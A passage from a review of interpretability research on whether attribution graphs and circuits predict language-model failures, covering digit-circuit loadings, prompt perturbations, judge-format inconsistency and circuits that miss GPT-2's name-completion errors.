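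Models almost always failed at low loadings and still often failed at high loadings. De Varda and colleagues conclude that this signal can be used to predict failure more confidently than success. But part of the difference comes from how common failure was. The median model failed on 93% of Italian problems, so predicting failure would usually have been right without looking at the circuit.

They also compared loading with other predictors in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness each one accounted for.

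| Language | Loading on the digit circuit | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy predicted correctness about as well as loading in English and clearly better in the other two languages, and it requires only one run of the model. Loading still added some information to entropy, and it did at least as well as two probes trained on digit problems to predict correctness from the model's activations. The comparison didn't account for problem difficulty. Half of the problems had two terms and half had three, which could affect both loading and accuracy.

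The reference circuit also has to come from problems the model can solve. For Llama-3.1-8B, loadings on a circuit traced from solved digit problems correlated with correctness at 0.30 to 0.38 in the three languages. With a circuit traced from failed problems, the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.11. There were only 400 failed problems, compared with 1,600 solved ones, so noise may explain some of the gap.

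### Adding one irrelevant word

If a change in the graph predicts failure, graphs should change more for prompts whose answers change. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to the end of each of 900 questions about science, mathematics and other subjects. The word was polite, random (such as "banana") or insulting, and didn't affect the right answer.

When the models had to answer with a single token, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 24.4% to 19.9% with a polite word and to about 16% with a random or highly toxic one. Llama-3.2-1B showed no reliable change. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

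The researchers then traced attribution graphs in three small models. They defined core nodes as the quarter of features whose activation varied least across the added words, and variant nodes as the quarter that varied most. The table shows the average size of the changes in both directions, along with those for random nodes.

| | Core nodes | Random nodes | Variant nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in activation | 41% | 122% | 202% |
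| Change in influence on the answer | 40% | 45% | 49% |

The first row mostly reflects how the researchers chose the nodes. The second row is a fairer test, and the groups hardly differ on it. On MMLU, the influence of variant nodes even changed less than that of core nodes.

On the science questions, core nodes lost 21% to 39% of their influence, depending on the kind of word, while variant nodes gained 17% to 70%. The average changes were small despite these percentages, at less than 0.1 standard deviations.

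Shimgekar and colleagues relate changes in the graphs to accuracy only across kinds of added word. More toxic words tended to produce larger changes in variant nodes, and in most models they also led to more errors. This doesn't show that the graph changes more on the questions where the answer changes. Testing that would require comparing, for the same added word, questions the model still answers correctly with questions it now gets wrong. Shimgekar and colleagues also don't test whether changes in the graph predict errors better than output confidence does.

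When a word such as "please" or a swear word was added to a prompt, the features it activated most strongly often represented the word itself. These features would probably appear in the graph whether or not the model still answered correctly, so a new prompt's graph can differ noticeably for a harmless reason.

### Signs of failure in the shape of a graph

Other researchers look for signs of failure in one graph at a time. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), they traced individual steps of a model's written reasoning and found that graphs for correct and incorrect steps differed in shape. In one case, the model gave −42 as the value of −(5 + (4 × 9)), and they changed its answer to the correct −41 by amplifying a multiplication feature from the graph.

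*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer questions using retrieved documents. It compares graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers in each of several datasets. The graphs for correct answers were deeper and showed more even use of the evidence.

By contrast, Palit and colleagues found that concentration was the better sign. They traced how probes detect toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and whether a question requires reasoning in Gemma-2-2B. Influence was more concentrated in the graphs for layers where the probes were accurate. Using 35 measures of graph shape, they predicted probe accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer. But each data point was one concept at one layer, averaged over prompts, so the result doesn't show which individual prompts a probe will get wrong. The studies measure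 different kinds of concentration, but together they suggest that there may be no single graph shape that indicates reliable behavior.

Some predictors also combine graph properties with measures of the model's confidence. *CodeCircuit* (2026) predicts whether generated code is correct using the probability of the top token and the entropy of the output, along with properties of the graph. Its overall accuracy therefore can't show how much the graph contributes.

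*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports a less promising result from failures on realistic instruction-following, programming and mathematics benchmarks. In a detailed analysis of 23 attribution graphs, no structural measure divided the failures into clear groups. This makes it harder to diagnose a failure from its graph, but the analysis covered only failures, so graph structure might still differ between failures and successes.

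Palit and colleagues also compared which features recur across prompts. For each concept, the graphs for 100 prompts shared a core set of features but differed in the peripheral ones. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Some of this difference may come from how the features were selected, since a feature that appears on only one or two prompts can't predict the score well across 100.

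The shared features also don't always represent the concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was almost equally active on positive and negative texts, so it probably detects film reviews. A feature in the graphs for 71 reasoning prompts responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual". Prompts can therefore share a core because they are the same kind of text, even when the probe should classify them differently.

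### One judgment, different verdicts

A model can give inconsistent answers to two prompts even if they share the part of the circuit that evaluates a text. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* gives an example with two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity at 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

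The researchers traced one circuit for ratings and another for labels such as "Yes" and "No", using the same texts. They call the shared part the latent evaluator and the remaining parts task formatters. Of the 17 attention heads they analyzed in the circuits for a grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, three were shared, nine belonged only to the rating circuit and five only to the label circuit.

Their main finding is that the shared part computes one judgment, which the format-specific parts then turn into an answer, sometimes unreliably. To test this, they copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt with a rating of 5 into a label prompt that would normally get a negative answer. The table shows how often the answer became positive. Asterisks mark results from 26 pairs or fewer.

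| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92%* | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8%* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5%* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25%* | 4% | – | 0% | 22%* |

The evidence is strong in Qwen2.5-7B, where the answer changed to "Yes" or "Entailment" and never to "5". The activations therefore carried a judgment that the label circuit could use, rather than a finished rating.

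In the other models, most transfers failed. The formatters may not work with activations from a rating prompt, especially when several labels compete, or the evaluator itself may work differently in the two formats. The researchers think the first explanation is more likely, partly because changing a single direction in the evaluator's activations still moved the models' ratings.

The study explains inconsistency by intervening on prompts. It doesn't test whether low circuit overlap predicts which texts will get inconsistent verdicts, or whether output confidence predicts this better. If its explanation is right, high overall overlap could be misleading, because a small difference just before the output can change the verdict.

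### Circuits that miss the model's errors

A circuit can reproduce a model's correct answers without including what causes its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on several tasks, including name completion in GPT-2 small, where the model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The table shows how often four circuits chose the same name as the model when the researchers replaced all activations outside each circuit with their averages.

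| Circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 circuit, found by hand | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Agreement on prompts the model answers correctly is weak evidence that a circuit captures the model's mechanism, because anything that solves the task will give the same answers. A rule that always chose the right name would match GPT-2 small on 99.1% of all prompts, while the 2022 circuit matches it on about 98.8%. The model's errors are more informative, since a circuit has to include whatever caused them in order to reproduce them.

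The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2-2B was wrong on 38% of the tracing prompts. A circuit with 1% of the edges still reproduced 80% of the model's correct choices but only 54% of its errors.

Errors may also be harder to reproduce because they tend to be close calls, where a small difference between circuit and model can change the answer. The researchers therefore compared errors with correct answers where the model's top two scores were equally close. On the same science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 55% of errors and 80% of all correct answers, but only 47% of the close correct answers, so errors were no longer harder to reproduce. For name completion, errors remained harder to reproduce with every circuit, so close calls can't fully explain the difference there.

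*Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses such margins to rank a model's errors. The method trains a model further so that a behavior depends on a smaller circuit. In 11 combinations of model and task, the researchers measured the probability that the circuit would give a lower margin to a prompt the original model got wrong than to one it got right. The median was 0.894, compared with 0.645 for a circuit of the same size found without the extra training. But the original model's own margin would score a perfect 1, because it defines which answers count as errors. A high score therefore doesn't show that the circuit gives any warning of errors beyond what the full model's output already provides.

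To find out what the 2022 circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of attention heads and token positions back to it. They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, and the model got 225 of these wrong. The share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while its agreement with the model on prompts the model got right fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Circuits with random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

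One cause of the errors was the object in the sentence, which doesn't affect which name is right. The researchers took 137 errors that only the larger circuit reproduced and replaced what the added heads read from the object, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. Two prompts that differ only in the object could therefore look the same within the 2022 circuit, even though GPT-2 small gets one right and the other wrong. Tracing each prompt separately might reveal the difference, but only if the method keeps the heads that respond to the object.
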